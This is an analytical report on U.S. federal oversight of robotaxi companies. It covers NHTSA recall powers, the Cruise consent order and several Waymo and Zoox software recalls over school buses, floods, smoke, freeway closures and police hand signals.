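In 1974, Congress allowed NHTSA to order a company to warn owners while a lawsuit continued, but the company did not have to make free repairs until the case ended. Such a warning would do little about a robotaxi fleet, because most of the notices would go to the company itself.

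After a recall, NHTSA can also open a recall query to investigate whether the recall covered the right vehicles and fixed the defect. Chen (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that NHTSA had opened one into Waymo's school-bus recall.

### Information requests, special orders and fines

NHTSA's main tool in a preliminary evaluation is the information request, a letter of detailed questions that the company must answer. The agency can use it to get detailed records of incidents that didn't involve a crash. In its school-bus request, NHTSA told Waymo to supply video of each possible traffic violation, including at least 30 seconds before and after it. NHTSA also asked for a reconstruction showing the car's planned path and its predictions of where other road users would go, with an explanation of the decision that led to the violation.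 If a remote employee was involved, Waymo had to include video of that involvement.

In one question, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which would let the agency calculate failures per encounter. A similar question about ambulances and fire engines could provide the failure rate at emergency scenes, which is missing from the public record. But Waymo could ask NHTSA to keep its answers confidential, so the public might not see the rate even if the agency had it.

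NHTSA sent the request on December 3, 2025, and gave Waymo 48 days to reply, though Waymo could ask for an extension. It also asked for complaints, lawsuits, police citations, the history of relevant software changes, and any further changes Waymo might make within 120 days.

A special order is more formal and requires a particular company to answer specific questions in writing. NHTSA can demand the answers under oath, as it did with Tesla's Cybercab. The Standing General Order relies on the same section of the law but applies to many companies.

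A company that does not answer an information request completely, accurately and on time faces the same daily fines as under the Standing General Order. In December 2025, each violation could cost a company up to $27,874 a day, and the maximum for a connected set of violations was about $139.4 million. A single daily violation would take almost 14 years to reach that maximum. Tesla faced about the same maximum in September 2026.

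Penalties for refusing a required recall could add up much faster because the law counts each vehicle as a separate violation. Waymo's flood recall covered 3,791 vehicles, so refusing to carry it out could have led to fines of up to about $106 million. These penalties generally apply when a company withholds information or fails to recall its vehicles, so NHTSA can't simply fine a company each time one of its cars delays an ambulance.

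### Why companies call recalls "voluntary"

Companies often describe a recall as voluntary when NHTSA has not ordered it. Even without an order, the law requires a manufacturer to tell NHTSA, notify owners and generally provide a free remedy once it knows of a defect and decides in good faith that the defect relates to safety.

The manufacturer has five working days from that decision to file a Part 573 report. Waymo's flood recall began on Friday, April 24, 2026, and NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) is dated May 1, five working days later. Waymo relied on an interim remedy while it developed a permanent one, which NHTSA required it to describe in an amended report.

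According to the same letter, Waymo will conduct the recall "pursuant to Federal law". NHTSA also reminds Waymo in the letter to send eight quarterly progress reports and then three annual ones, so the agency could be checking on the recall for about five years.

A company that changes its software without a recall has none of these duties. For example, Waymo changed how its cars handle dark intersections after San Francisco's power outage but did not file a recall, so it did not have to publish a history of the problem or send NHTSA progress reports on the fix. That was lawful if the problem was not a safety defect, but Waymo made the initial decision about whether it was one.

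The deadline has a similar weakness. It starts only when the company decides that a safety defect exists, so the company has a reason to keep studying the problem. NHTSA can seek a penalty if it believes the company waited too long, but it first has to find out what the company knew and when.

A recall can also weaken a company's later arguments about what counts as a defect. When Waymo recalled its cars over police hand signals, it accepted that the failure it described related to motor vehicle safety. This doesn't bind a court or another company, but it would be awkward for Waymo to argue later that a very similar failure was unrelated to safety.

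### What NHTSA did about Cruise

Cruise's crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023 shows how several of these tools work together. A hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The car braked but could not avoid hitting the pedestrian, who fell underneath it. The car then stopped, started moving again and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet.

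The version of the Standing General Order then in force required a report within one day and an update on the tenth day. On October 3, Cruise gave NHTSA video that included the aftermath of the crash. But its written reports on October 3 and October 11 did not mention the dragging, which Cruise added on November 3. NHTSA asserted that Cruise had known about the dragging when it filed both earlier reports. Cruise had not hidden everything from the agency, which had the video, but anyone relying on the written reports would have missed the worst part of the crash.

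After California regulators called the cars a danger to the public, Cruise suspended driverless operations nationwide. About a month after the crash, it recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to Newsday.

NHTSA and Cruise signed the consent order on September 26, 2024, almost a year after the crash. A consent order is a settlement whose terms the government can enforce in court. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million, submit a plan for better crash reporting and accept extra supervision for two years, which NHTSA could extend to three.

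The order does not explain how the two sides reached $1.5 million. One way to assess it is to count each incomplete report as a new violation every day until Cruise corrected it, which gives 31 days for one report and 23 for the other. At the December 2025 limit of $27,874 a day, the total is about $1.5 million, so by this measure Cruise paid roughly the maximum for the two reports. But in return for the payment, NHTSA also gave up penalties over all of Cruise's earlier crash reports, including four others that the company had corrected.

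The supervision may have been more valuable than the money. Cruise had to report every 90 days on its software updates, its safety benchmarks and the miles it had driven in each ZIP code. NHTSA later declined to collect mileage from the whole industry. Cruise also had to report significant traffic violations it knew about, even if police had not issued a citation. If a company operating today had a similar duty, NHTSA could learn of cases in which its cars failed to yield to fire engines but did not hit them.

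In practice, these reports had little time to be useful, because General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

Cruise's penalty was for incomplete crash reporting, not for injuring the pedestrian, and the order left NHTSA's separate defect investigation open. The case is a poor model for punishing interference with first responders, because a company has no crash report to file when its robotaxi blocks an ambulance without a crash. NHTSA would have to get the facts through a defect investigation or persuade the company to report them under a settlement.

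### The limits of NHTSA's power

California revoked the license it had given Cruise, but NHTSA had not issued one that it could revoke. The federal approach lets companies deploy new technology unless it proves unsafe. Morrison called this approach "elegant and effective", according to Autonomy Global's *Driving Autonomy, Defending Stability*. It spares companies a long wait for approval, but opening an investigation does not take any cars off the road, so NHTSA has to gather its evidence while the fleet keeps driving.

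Delay would also be a particular problem for NHTSA in a lawsuit over an ADS. Unlike the wheels in GM's trucks, a robotaxi's software may change many times before a trial, and the company may claim that it has already fixed the problem. NHTSA would then have to show that the newer version still had the defect, or argue about software that no longer runs on any car. The company would still have good reasons to avoid a lawsuit, including bad publicity and the risk that a state would suspend its cars in the meantime.

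Investigations also need staff who understand the technology. The school-bus request contained 12 questions, one of them with 19 parts, and asked for video and an explanation of each failure. NHTSA staff have to check the answers, and if several robotaxi companies shared a problem, they could have to repeat this work for each company. In its 2016 bulletin, NHTSA acknowledged that it might need more expertise to evaluate automated technology and promised to obtain it if necessary.

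## Waymo and stopped school buses, from first incident to recall query

In under 14 months, Waymo's trouble with stopped school buses led to a federal investigation, a recall and a second investigation into whether the recall had worked. When Waymo filed the recall, its cars had not hit anyone at a stopped school bus, so the problem did not show up in its crash rate.

### The incident in Atlanta

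A school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop arm from the driver's side while children get on or off. Every state requires traffic in both directions to stop for it on an undivided two-lane road, but the rules for wider roads vary (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo with nobody at the wheel came out of a side street in Atlanta toward the right side of a bus that was letting students off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near the students and continued down the road past the stop arm. NHTSA learned of the incident from the media and opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25013, on October 17. The agency had only one report, but Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and it considered it very likely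 that similar incidents had already happened.

The news from Atlanta led the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) to review video from its own buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. By November 20, the district had counted 19 violations by Waymo vehicles since the start of the school year. Its bus drivers had not reported any of them, so a district without cameras might never have noticed. Austin ISD had put stop-arm cameras on all its buses in 2016.

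### A rule for clearing the way

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation of the defect. Its automated driving system has features that keep the car from holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. These features began causing the problem only after Waymo released software on August 20, 2025 that changed how the system predicted what other road users would do next. Most of the fleet had the new software by mid-September.

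After that, a car would slow or stop for a school bus. But the system sometimes calculated that the car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the way, even though the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

Two sensible rules conflicted, and the software gave priority to the wrong one. This could happen without any sensor or other part failing, so it looks like what ISO 21448 calls an insufficiency of specification. Waymo's remedy reversed the priority, so that staying put for a school bus outranks getting out of another vehicle's way. The update also made other changes to the cars' behavior around school buses, which Waymo did not describe.

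The defect is relevant to emergency scenes because Morrison told developers in the July letter that their cars must get out of the way of emergency crews. A company that makes its cars quicker to move aside for an ambulance has to check that they have not also become quicker to pass a school bus. It has to repeat that check after later updates, because a change to one part of the software can make another part dangerous, as happened with Waymo's feature between July and September 2025.

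### From the software fix to the recall

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| September 22 | First event that Waymo later tied to the defect: a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then drives on |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens PE25013 |
| October 30 | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular update |
| November 5 to 17 | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars |
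| November 24 | NHTSA asks Waymo whether it plans a recall |
| December 2 | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall |
| December 3 | NHTSA sends Waymo a detailed information request |
| December 10 | Waymo files recall 25E084 |

The first event in Waymo's chronology happened on the same day as the Atlanta incident, but it may have been a different encounter. Waymo found it through its own monitoring and described the car as slowing rather than stopping.

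The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked the defect to no collisions and to 12 citations, all dated between September 25 and November 14. It said the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus, but accepted that driving past a stopped bus may increase the risk of a collision.

Waymo knew the cause by October 30 and considered the problem urgent enough for a special update, but it took another 33 days to decide on a recall. By then every affected car had the fix. Eight days before the decision, the director of NHTSA's defects office had emailed Waymo to ask whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The timing suggests that this question helped prompt the decision. But Waymo's committee had also begun analyzing the risk on October 30, and the Safety Board may have been waiting for the results.

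The recall put Waymo's account of the cause on the public record, along with its claim to have updated every car by November 17. NHTSA and the school districts could then check that claim. Because the fix was already in place, the recall did not change how the cars drove.

NHTSA's information request of December 3 covered more than the defect in the recall. The agency asked about any case in which a Waymo passed a bus that was loading, unloading or about to do either, whatever the reason. It also asked when the software or a remote employee may decide that a car can pass a stopped bus. For each incident, NHTSA asked for the software version the car was running, which would let it separate violations before the fix from those after it.

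### How often human drivers pass school buses

Before it decided on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board reviewed how often human drivers improperly pass school buses, but Waymo did not include the rates in its recall report. The National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services estimates from surveys that drivers illegally pass school buses about 42 million times a year. In Austin, the school district had mailed more than 6,700 school bus citations since August 2025, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

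Waymo's 19 violations equal about 0.3% of those citations, but its cars were also a small part of Austin's traffic. They did better than human drivers only if they accounted for more than roughly 0.3% of all encounters with stopped buses, and nobody has published that share. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January 2026 that the cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country and that he was confident they outperform human drivers. He may be right, but outsiders would need the numbers of encounters and failures to verify his claim.

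A sound comparison could settle whether children would be safer if people drove those trips instead. A safety board can reasonably ask this, particularly if it is considering taking cars off the road while engineers work on a fix.

The comparison with human drivers cannot settle whether the software has a defect, because under *Wheels* and NHTSA's 2016 bulletin the failure rate of similar vehicles is only part of the assessment. Waymo also knew the cause and could correct it on every car in less than two weeks. Careless human drivers can't be updated that way, so when a problem is this easy to fix, it is hard to call the risk reasonable just because many people drive worse.

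Waymo's Safety Board evidently did not think the comparison ruled out a recall, but in public the company relied on a different comparison. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reported that when Waymo announced the recall, it cited twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have. It gave a local television station the same figure in response to one of the Austin violations, according to Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. The figure agrees with Waymo's published data, but it covers all of the cars' driving, very little of which happens beside a stopped school bus. A fleet could have an excellent pedestrian record overall and still be unusually bad at handling stopped school buses.

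### Violations after the fix

Austin ISD doubted from the start that Waymo had fixed the problem. In a November 20 letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district's lawyers complained that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo wrote on November 5 to reassure the district that updates were in place. In one of those five, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

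Those five violations don't necessarily show that the fix failed, because the cars involved may have been running the old software. Waymo was still installing the fix until November 17, and the last of the 19 violations was on November 14, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. If the cars had not yet been updated, Waymo's reassurance was premature.

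That explanation doesn't account for the later violations. On December 19, a bus camera recorded a Waymo moving through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus. By mid-January, Austin ISD had confirmed 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025, Blad reported.

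The cars also seemed to have more than one problem with school buses. Atlanta's count begins three months before Waymo released the faulty software. Across all its cities, Waymo tied only 12 citations to the defect, although Austin's cameras alone had recorded 19 violations by November 14.

Both districts asked Waymo not to operate while children were traveling to and from school. Austin ISD wanted the cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until Waymo could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused, and believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The request was demanding because it would have kept the cars off Austin's streets for more than eight hours every school day, including both rush hours. But Waymo's reason for refusing, that the fixes worked, became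 harder to defend once violations continued in December and January.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own investigation on January 23, 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the NTSB's preliminary account, describes an incident in Austin on January 12. A bus had stopped on a street with two through lanes in each direction, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent Waymo's remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

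This failure differed from the one in the recall. The car had stopped correctly, and the immediate cause of the violation was an employee's wrong answer. A change to the rules about priority vehicles could not have prevented that. The software was also partly at fault, because it needed help to interpret flashing lights and stop arms in clear daylight. Waymo had told the television station that it was collecting data with Austin ISD on different light patterns, so it may already have known that its cars had trouble reading them.

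Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo moved. Waymo would look quite good compared with those drivers, because its car at least stopped, but the comparison would not reduce the danger to a child who stepped into the road after the employee had answered.

The NTSB was still investigating the school bus incidents in November 2026. NHTSA is separately investigating a Waymo that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on January 23, but that incident does not appear to have involved a school bus.

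### What the recall query can do

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query can concern the scope of an earlier recall, its remedy or both. Two weeks earlier, NHTSA had opened one into a Ford recall after five owners complained that their rear-view cameras still froze after the repair. On October 30, it opened another into battery packs for trucks and buses because manufacturers had to keep adding vehicles to their recalls.

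In the Waymo query, NHTSA will assess whether the 2025 update was an adequate remedy and look for the causes of the violations that followed. It closed PE25013 in favor of the query, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

NHTSA is in a stronger position than it was in October 2025 because Waymo has already accepted that driving past a stopped school bus due to this software fault is a safety defect. But Waymo could argue that the later violations have other causes and fall outside the recall, and the January 12 incident would support that argument. In its 2025 information request, NHTSA defined Waymo's system to include related systems "on or off the vehicle", which seems broad enough to cover the software that remote employees use, but it would be harder to describe an employee's mistake as a defect in motor vehicle equipment.

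NHTSA's main evidence is that most of the incidents it identified during PE25013 happened after the update of November 17, 2025. It has kept the total confidential. Violations continued after the update, but they may have become less frequent, because the period after the update may have been much longer than the period before it. Suppose NHTSA counted 40 incidents in the nine weeks between mid-September and the update, and 60 in the roughly 38 school weeks after it. Most would have come after the update, but the weekly number would have fallen from 4.4 to 1.6, even as Waymo's fleet was growing. If NHTSA's list stops in early 2026, the same majority would suggest that the update barely helped. NHTSA has asked Waymo for the number of school bus encounters, which it could use to determine whether the violation rate fell.

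If the remedy is inadequate, NHTSA can press Waymo for a new or expanded recall. If Waymo refused, the agency would have to follow the slower process of seeking a court order. A new recall could include an interim remedy, such as keeping cars away from bus routes at certain hours, similar to what Austin ISD asked for in 2025. NHTSA could also find the existing remedy adequate and close the query.

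Waymo responded that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, because the period includes several months of school. Waymo's statement also implies that citations continued for months after the update that was supposed to solve the problem. Citations are an incomplete measure because they depend on a camera or a police officer recording or seeing the violation, and the first event that Waymo tied to the defect did not lead to one.

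The query was still open in early December 2026.

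## Recalls over smoke, floods, closed lanes and police hand signals

Between April and November 2026, Waymo and Zoox filed five recalls over how their cars behaved around floods, fires, roadworks and police officers. Waymo reported a collision in only one of these cases. If NHTSA had looked only at crashes, it would have had little reason to want the other four recalls.

### Recalling cars that stay on the road

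Robotaxi companies can skip the owner notices sent in an ordinary recall. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox said it has no owners or dealers to notify because it has never offered its cars for sale. The cars also usually stay in service during a recall. When Waymo recalled its entire driverless fleet in November, Hogan noted that the taxis "aren't going anywhere", because the remedy is a software update.

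The fix often comes before the recall. Waymo had updated every affected car more than three weeks before it filed the school-bus recall. In May 2025, Waymo filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) for 1,212 vehicles. It covered software released before November 7, 2024, so the replacement had already been out for six months.

The number of vehicles in a robotaxi recall shows the size of the fleet, not how serious the fault is. Cars in a fleet share their software, so Waymo and Zoox report that 100% of their recalled vehicles have the defect. A recall of 105 Zoox cars could therefore concern a worse problem than a recall of 4,488 Waymos.

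A recall benefits the public mainly through the record it creates. When Waymo suspended freeway driving in May 2026, it gave no details of the incidents that led to the suspension, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*. A month later, it had to file a report with the dates, the metropolitan areas, the number of cars and the meetings at which its committees discussed the incidents. NHTSA's crash data could not have included any of this, because the cars had not hit anything.

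However, the record is often late and can lack detail. A Waymo drove into floodwater on April 20, and NHTSA announced the recall on May 12, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026). The Part 573 report form has a field for the cause of the defect, but Waymo and Zoox left it blank in their reports on floods, freeway work zones and smoke. Waymo partly explained the work-zone failures elsewhere on the form. Zoox investigated the root cause of its car's failure but did not publish its findings.

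| Recall | Vehicles | Trigger | Defect | Reported harm | Interim remedy | Final remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, floods (26E026) | 3,791 | An empty car entered a flooded road on April 20 | On faster roads, cars may slow for deep water but not stop | No injuries mentioned | Limits on driving where faster roads might flood, from April 20 | Still in development in May |
| Waymo, freeway work zones (26E035) | 3,871 | 13 cars entered work zones on April 11, April 19 and May 18 | Cars may enter a freeway work zone and drive at speed | No collisions or injuries | Freeway restrictions | Software update on all cars by June 29 |
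| Zoox, heavy smoke (26E044) | 105 | An empty car entered a fire scene on June 20 | Cars may not detect and respond to heavy smoke | No injuries | Extra measures to keep cars away from fires | Software update on July 15 |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes (26E086) | 4,488 | 11 incidents between October 1 and November 9 | Cars may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it | No collisions or injuries | No freeway driving | Still in development on November 30 |
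| Waymo, manual traffic control (filed the same day as 26E086) | 4,488 | A collision after a car lost sight of an officer | Cars may not stay stopped for hand signals | One collision | None reported | Software update finished on November 6, before the filing |

### Keeping cars away from floods

The flood recall began with an empty Waymo in San Antonio, on a road with a 40 mph speed limit (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones*, 2026). According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The sensors apparently worked, and the mistake was the decision to continue.

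Waymo said the defect was limited to "higher speed roadways" but didn't explain why speed matters. One plausible reason is that the software was less likely to stop in a fast lane because a stopped car may be hit from behind. Continuing to drive would be reasonable in a shallow puddle but not in deep water.

Waymo responded the same day by using weather controls and changes to the cars' maps to keep them away from faster roads that might flood. In the report, Waymo defines the recalled equipment as its driving system "prior to operational changes made on April 20". It thus treated a new limit on where the cars could drive as a change to the product, even though it had not yet finished better software for handling floods.

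A company can apply this kind of interim remedy within hours, and the remedy can work before engineers understand why the software fails. It also gives the company time to consider a recall without leaving the cars exposed to the same danger. Waymo's Safety Board decided on the flood recall four days after the incident. Zoox took 17 days to decide on its smoke recall, and Waymo took 58 days to decide on its work-zone recall, counting from the first event in each report.

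But this kind of restriction requires the company to predict where the danger will be. Forecasts and maps can help it identify a low road that floods in heavy rain, but not a street that will flood from a burst water main. Fires are even harder to predict. The restriction is almost useless for police hand signals, since an officer may start directing traffic at any intersection.

An interim remedy can also last a long time. In its May 11 reply to Waymo, NHTSA marked the flood filing "Remedy Not Supplied" but set no date for the amended report it required. Waymo has a commercial reason to finish a permanent remedy, because it loses trips whenever it keeps cars off a road, but that reason is weak if the restriction applies only in rare storms.

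### Zoox and the smoke

On June 20, 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi came to a fire scene that was behind heavy smoke and had no cones around it. The car drove into the scene, then braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote employee, whom Zoox calls a "teleguidance tactician", guided the car as it reversed. Responders then put out cones that blocked two of the three through lanes.

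Nobody was hurt. Zoox's report does not include the city, how long the car was in the scene, or whether the crew lost any time. Remote assistance seems to have worked as intended, since the car drove out without a responder having to move it. That matters because a Zoox has no steering wheel for a responder to use.

The cones would probably have helped, but they came too late. A car that relies on cones to recognize a fire scene will perform worst in the first few minutes, when crews are busy with the fire.

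Zoox reported the incident to NHTSA on June 25, as NHTSA's Automated Vehicle Exemption Program required. The Standing General Order would not have required a report, because Zoox's account describes no impact.

Over the next two weeks, Zoox looked for similar events and found none. It also talked to NHTSA about how serious the problem was, how often it might happen and what caused it. Its Safety Committee decided on July 7 to issue a recall, and Zoox filed the report on July 8.

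That was also the date of Morrison's letter to developers. If Morrison meant Zoox's recall when he later welcomed a recall as a response to the letter, he overstated the letter's influence, because Zoox had made its decision the day before. Its earlier conversations with NHTSA more likely influenced the decision, though Zoox may have learned during them that a letter was coming.

Zoox amended its report on July 16, slightly changing its account of the interim remedy. In the July 8 version, Zoox mentioned extra measures to keep cars away from fires as part of its review, but gave no date for them. In the amended version, it said it took these measures after deciding on the recall. If so, its cars drove for at least 17 days after the fire without the added protection. Waymo restricted its cars less than a day after the flood.

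The description of the final remedy is vague too. In the report, Zoox says the update improves an existing ability to detect and respond to heavy smoke. But its statement to Bloomberg, quoted in Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*, describes "adding the ability to detect and respond to heavy smoke in certain situations". It matters whether the old software handled smoke poorly or could not recognize it at all. Zoox also did not say in which situations the new software works.

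Zoox wrote in the filing that driving with reduced visibility near an emergency scene could increase the risk of a crash "or impede first responders". NHTSA repeated both risks in its reply, *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026). So a manufacturer and the regulator have both listed interference with emergency crews as a consequence of a safety defect. Because crash risk was also present, the two documents do not settle whether a court would accept interference alone as grounds for a safety defect, but they would help NHTSA argue that it should be considered alongside crash risk.

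Zoox recalled its cars after a single event. NHTSA could argue, in line with its 2016 bulletin, that one event is enough when the cause is known, but a company could contest that for years. Companies that recall their cars voluntarily give NHTSA more than it could easily win in a lawsuit.

### When the officer disappears from view

Waymo announced two recalls together, but only the one over manual traffic control followed a collision. According to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, a Waymo followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Rivers describes the problem as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals.

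An officer was probably holding the car at an intersection when another vehicle passed between them. The car then pulled out, probably because it could no longer detect the officer overriding the traffic light. This is an inference from two short descriptions, and Reuters did not report where the collision happened, what the car hit or whether anyone was hurt.

A person waiting at the intersection would know that the officer was still there behind the truck. To behave the same way, a driverless car has to keep following an instruction after it loses sight of the person who gave it, but it is hard to decide for how long. A slow bus could cause the same collision again if the software drops the instruction after two seconds, while a car that never drops it may sit at a green light after the officer has left.

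The failure is close to the opposite of what happened after the Austin shooting in March, when police waved the Waymos forward and the cars did not move. Making a car hold its position longer could prevent the collision but make the Austin problem worse. Waymo described the recall's aim broadly, as better responses to commands from police and other emergency personnel at intersections. The update may therefore address both problems, but Waymo has not published enough about it to tell.

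This collision would barely affect Waymo's crash rate. The fleet drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and one more crash over that distance adds 0.02 per million miles. But Waymo considered the problem serious enough to recall 4,488 vehicles. A crash rate counts every collision equally, but the decision to recall can depend on what a collision reveals about the software.

Waymo finished the update on November 6 and filed the recall 13 days later. Also on November 6, it updated how its cars handled closed freeway lanes, but that update proved inadequate within three days.

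### Closed lanes in June and November

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) dates the first event to April 11, 2026, when a car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone. Five more cars did so on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added measures to improve how it learned about and responded to closures.

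On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. The April restrictions did not prevent this, and Waymo's report leaves unclear whether they had ended by then or had never covered the Bay Area.

The Bay Area failures were probably harder to fix than the ones in Phoenix, where the closures were planned in advance and Waymo could in principle have marked them on its maps. In the Bay Area, Waymo concluded that the cars had failed to recognize the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A car avoiding merging traffic may treat an empty lane behind a row of cones as the safest place to go.

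A passenger's account fits this explanation. Elliot Slade told The Washington Times (2026) that the Waymo "started freaking out" as the lanes merged. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a May incident in which police chased a Waymo as it sped through a construction zone with a couple inside.

Waymo again restricted freeway driving on May 19. Its Safety Board reviewed the problem on June 1, asked for more information, and decided on a recall on June 8. Because freeway driving was already restricted, the delay probably reduced safety very little, but it kept the details from the public for longer.

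In the amended report of July 2, NHTSA has Waymo's description of the remedy:

- The software became better at recognizing freeway construction zones.
- Avoiding a construction zone gained priority over some other freeway hazards.
- A car now slows down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone.
- In a construction zone, a car responds better to emergency vehicles.
- Waymo improved its tracking of planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that enters one.

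The changed priorities could also keep a car in a lane it should leave. Drivers sometimes have a good reason to cross a line of cones, for example to avoid a truck that has lost its load, and software that gives the cones too much weight might not cross. Waymo wrote that it now prioritizes construction zones "more appropriately", but that wording leaves unclear how it handled this risk.

Waymo started installing the update on June 16, began returning to freeways on June 25 and had updated every driverless car by June 29. But Rivers reports eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. The next day, a Waymo tried to get past police who were slowing freeway traffic in a rolling roadblock. After California barred the cars from its freeways, Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide and filed the second recall.

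The November defect may have been different from the June one. The second recall covers all closed lanes, including those police close because of a crash or debris rather than construction. It also includes Waymo's sixth-generation driving system, which the June recall left out because cars with that system could not yet drive on freeways without a person at the wheel. Some of the later incidents may therefore have involved cars that never needed the June remedy.

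The three cars on November 9 are difficult to explain this way. According to the new filing, quoted by Wilkins, they entered lanes "marked with cones as being closed for construction". Seven cars had done nearly the same thing in May, and Waymo had designed the June remedy to prevent it. The remedy was probably incomplete, but it may also have worked at first and then been weakened by a later software update. The school-bus fault began with a software update.

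Waymo has not released the figures needed to tell whether the remedy helped. Its reports list 13 entries on three days in the spring and 11 incidents over 40 days in the fall, but a fair comparison would need the number of freeway miles driven or, better, the number of closures the cars encountered. The spring list is also incomplete, because Waymo says it considered "other events". The entries tend to cluster, so the seven on May 18 may reflect one badly handled row of cones.

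None of these incidents caused a collision, but that is only slightly reassuring. The rule for deaths per mile also applies here. If something has not happened in 24 tries, its true probability could still be as high as about 3 ÷ 24, or 12%. Because the entries came in groups, 24 overstates the amount of evidence. Even a 1% chance of a collision each time a car enters a closed lane at freeway speed would alarm the people working there.

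Hogan makes a similar point about the rolling roadblock. He doubts it would have ended very badly, since Waymos are good at not hitting things. But a car that gets past the police may reach a stretch of freeway that workers believe is empty.

### Who checks the fix

The companies decide when their own remedies are good enough. Waymo filed its description of the June remedy a week after its cars had returned to freeways. Zoox installed its smoke update on July 15 and reported it on July 16, the same date as NHTSA's reply. The agency may have discussed the fixes with both companies beforehand, but it could hardly have tested the finished Zoox software overnight.

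Both companies' reports show when the remedy was installed, but neither describes any tests or contains other evidence that the remedy works. Waymo could have stated how many closed lanes its updated cars had passed and how many they had entered, on the road or in simulation, so that NHTSA could compare those figures with the incidents in October.

NHTSA's replies are mostly routine. In *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), the agency summarizes the defect, notes that a remedy is on the way and reminds Waymo of its legal duties. These include sending quarterly progress reports, starting after the quarter in which the company notifies purchasers. Waymo has no purchasers, so it is not obvious when the first report would be due.

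The progress reports would not help much anyway. They mainly show how many vehicles a manufacturer has repaired, which matters when owners ignore recall notices, but a robotaxi company can repair every car in two weeks. For these recalls, NHTSA needs to know how often the repaired cars still make the mistake.

In its reply to Zoox, NHTSA also points out that a manufacturer that has reported a defect may not sell the affected vehicles until it has fixed them. This protects the customers of an ordinary carmaker. The ban puts little pressure on Zoox because it does not sell its cars, although the ban might apply to new vehicles that Zoox delivers to its fleet.

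In the school-bus case, NHTSA opened its recall query almost 11 months after Waymo filed the recall. In the closed-lane case, Waymo filed a second recall sooner, about five months after the first, but only after 11 more incidents and a state ban.

Another weakness is that each recall deals with one kind of mistake. Zoox's update deals with smoke, only one of the cues in Morrison's letter, so trouble with flares might require another recall. Neither of Waymo's two November recalls seems to cover the rolling roadblock, which did not involve an ordinary closed lane or an officer at an intersection. Waymo may be fixing that problem as well, but the published descriptions do not commit the company to doing so.

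Narrow recalls are easier to verify. If Waymo promises that its cars will stay out of closed freeway lanes, a single video can show a car breaking that promise. A promise to handle emergency scenes properly would cover more situations but be much harder to check.

But the fixes can also interfere with each other. Hogan asks what happens if an officer directs a robotaxi along a detour that leads onto a highway where it is not allowed to drive. Waymo could realistically face this problem, because its hand-signal recall is supposed to make its cars follow the officer, while its interim remedy for closed lanes keeps them off freeways. The car might stop at the ramp and wait for remote assistance, blocking traffic behind it.

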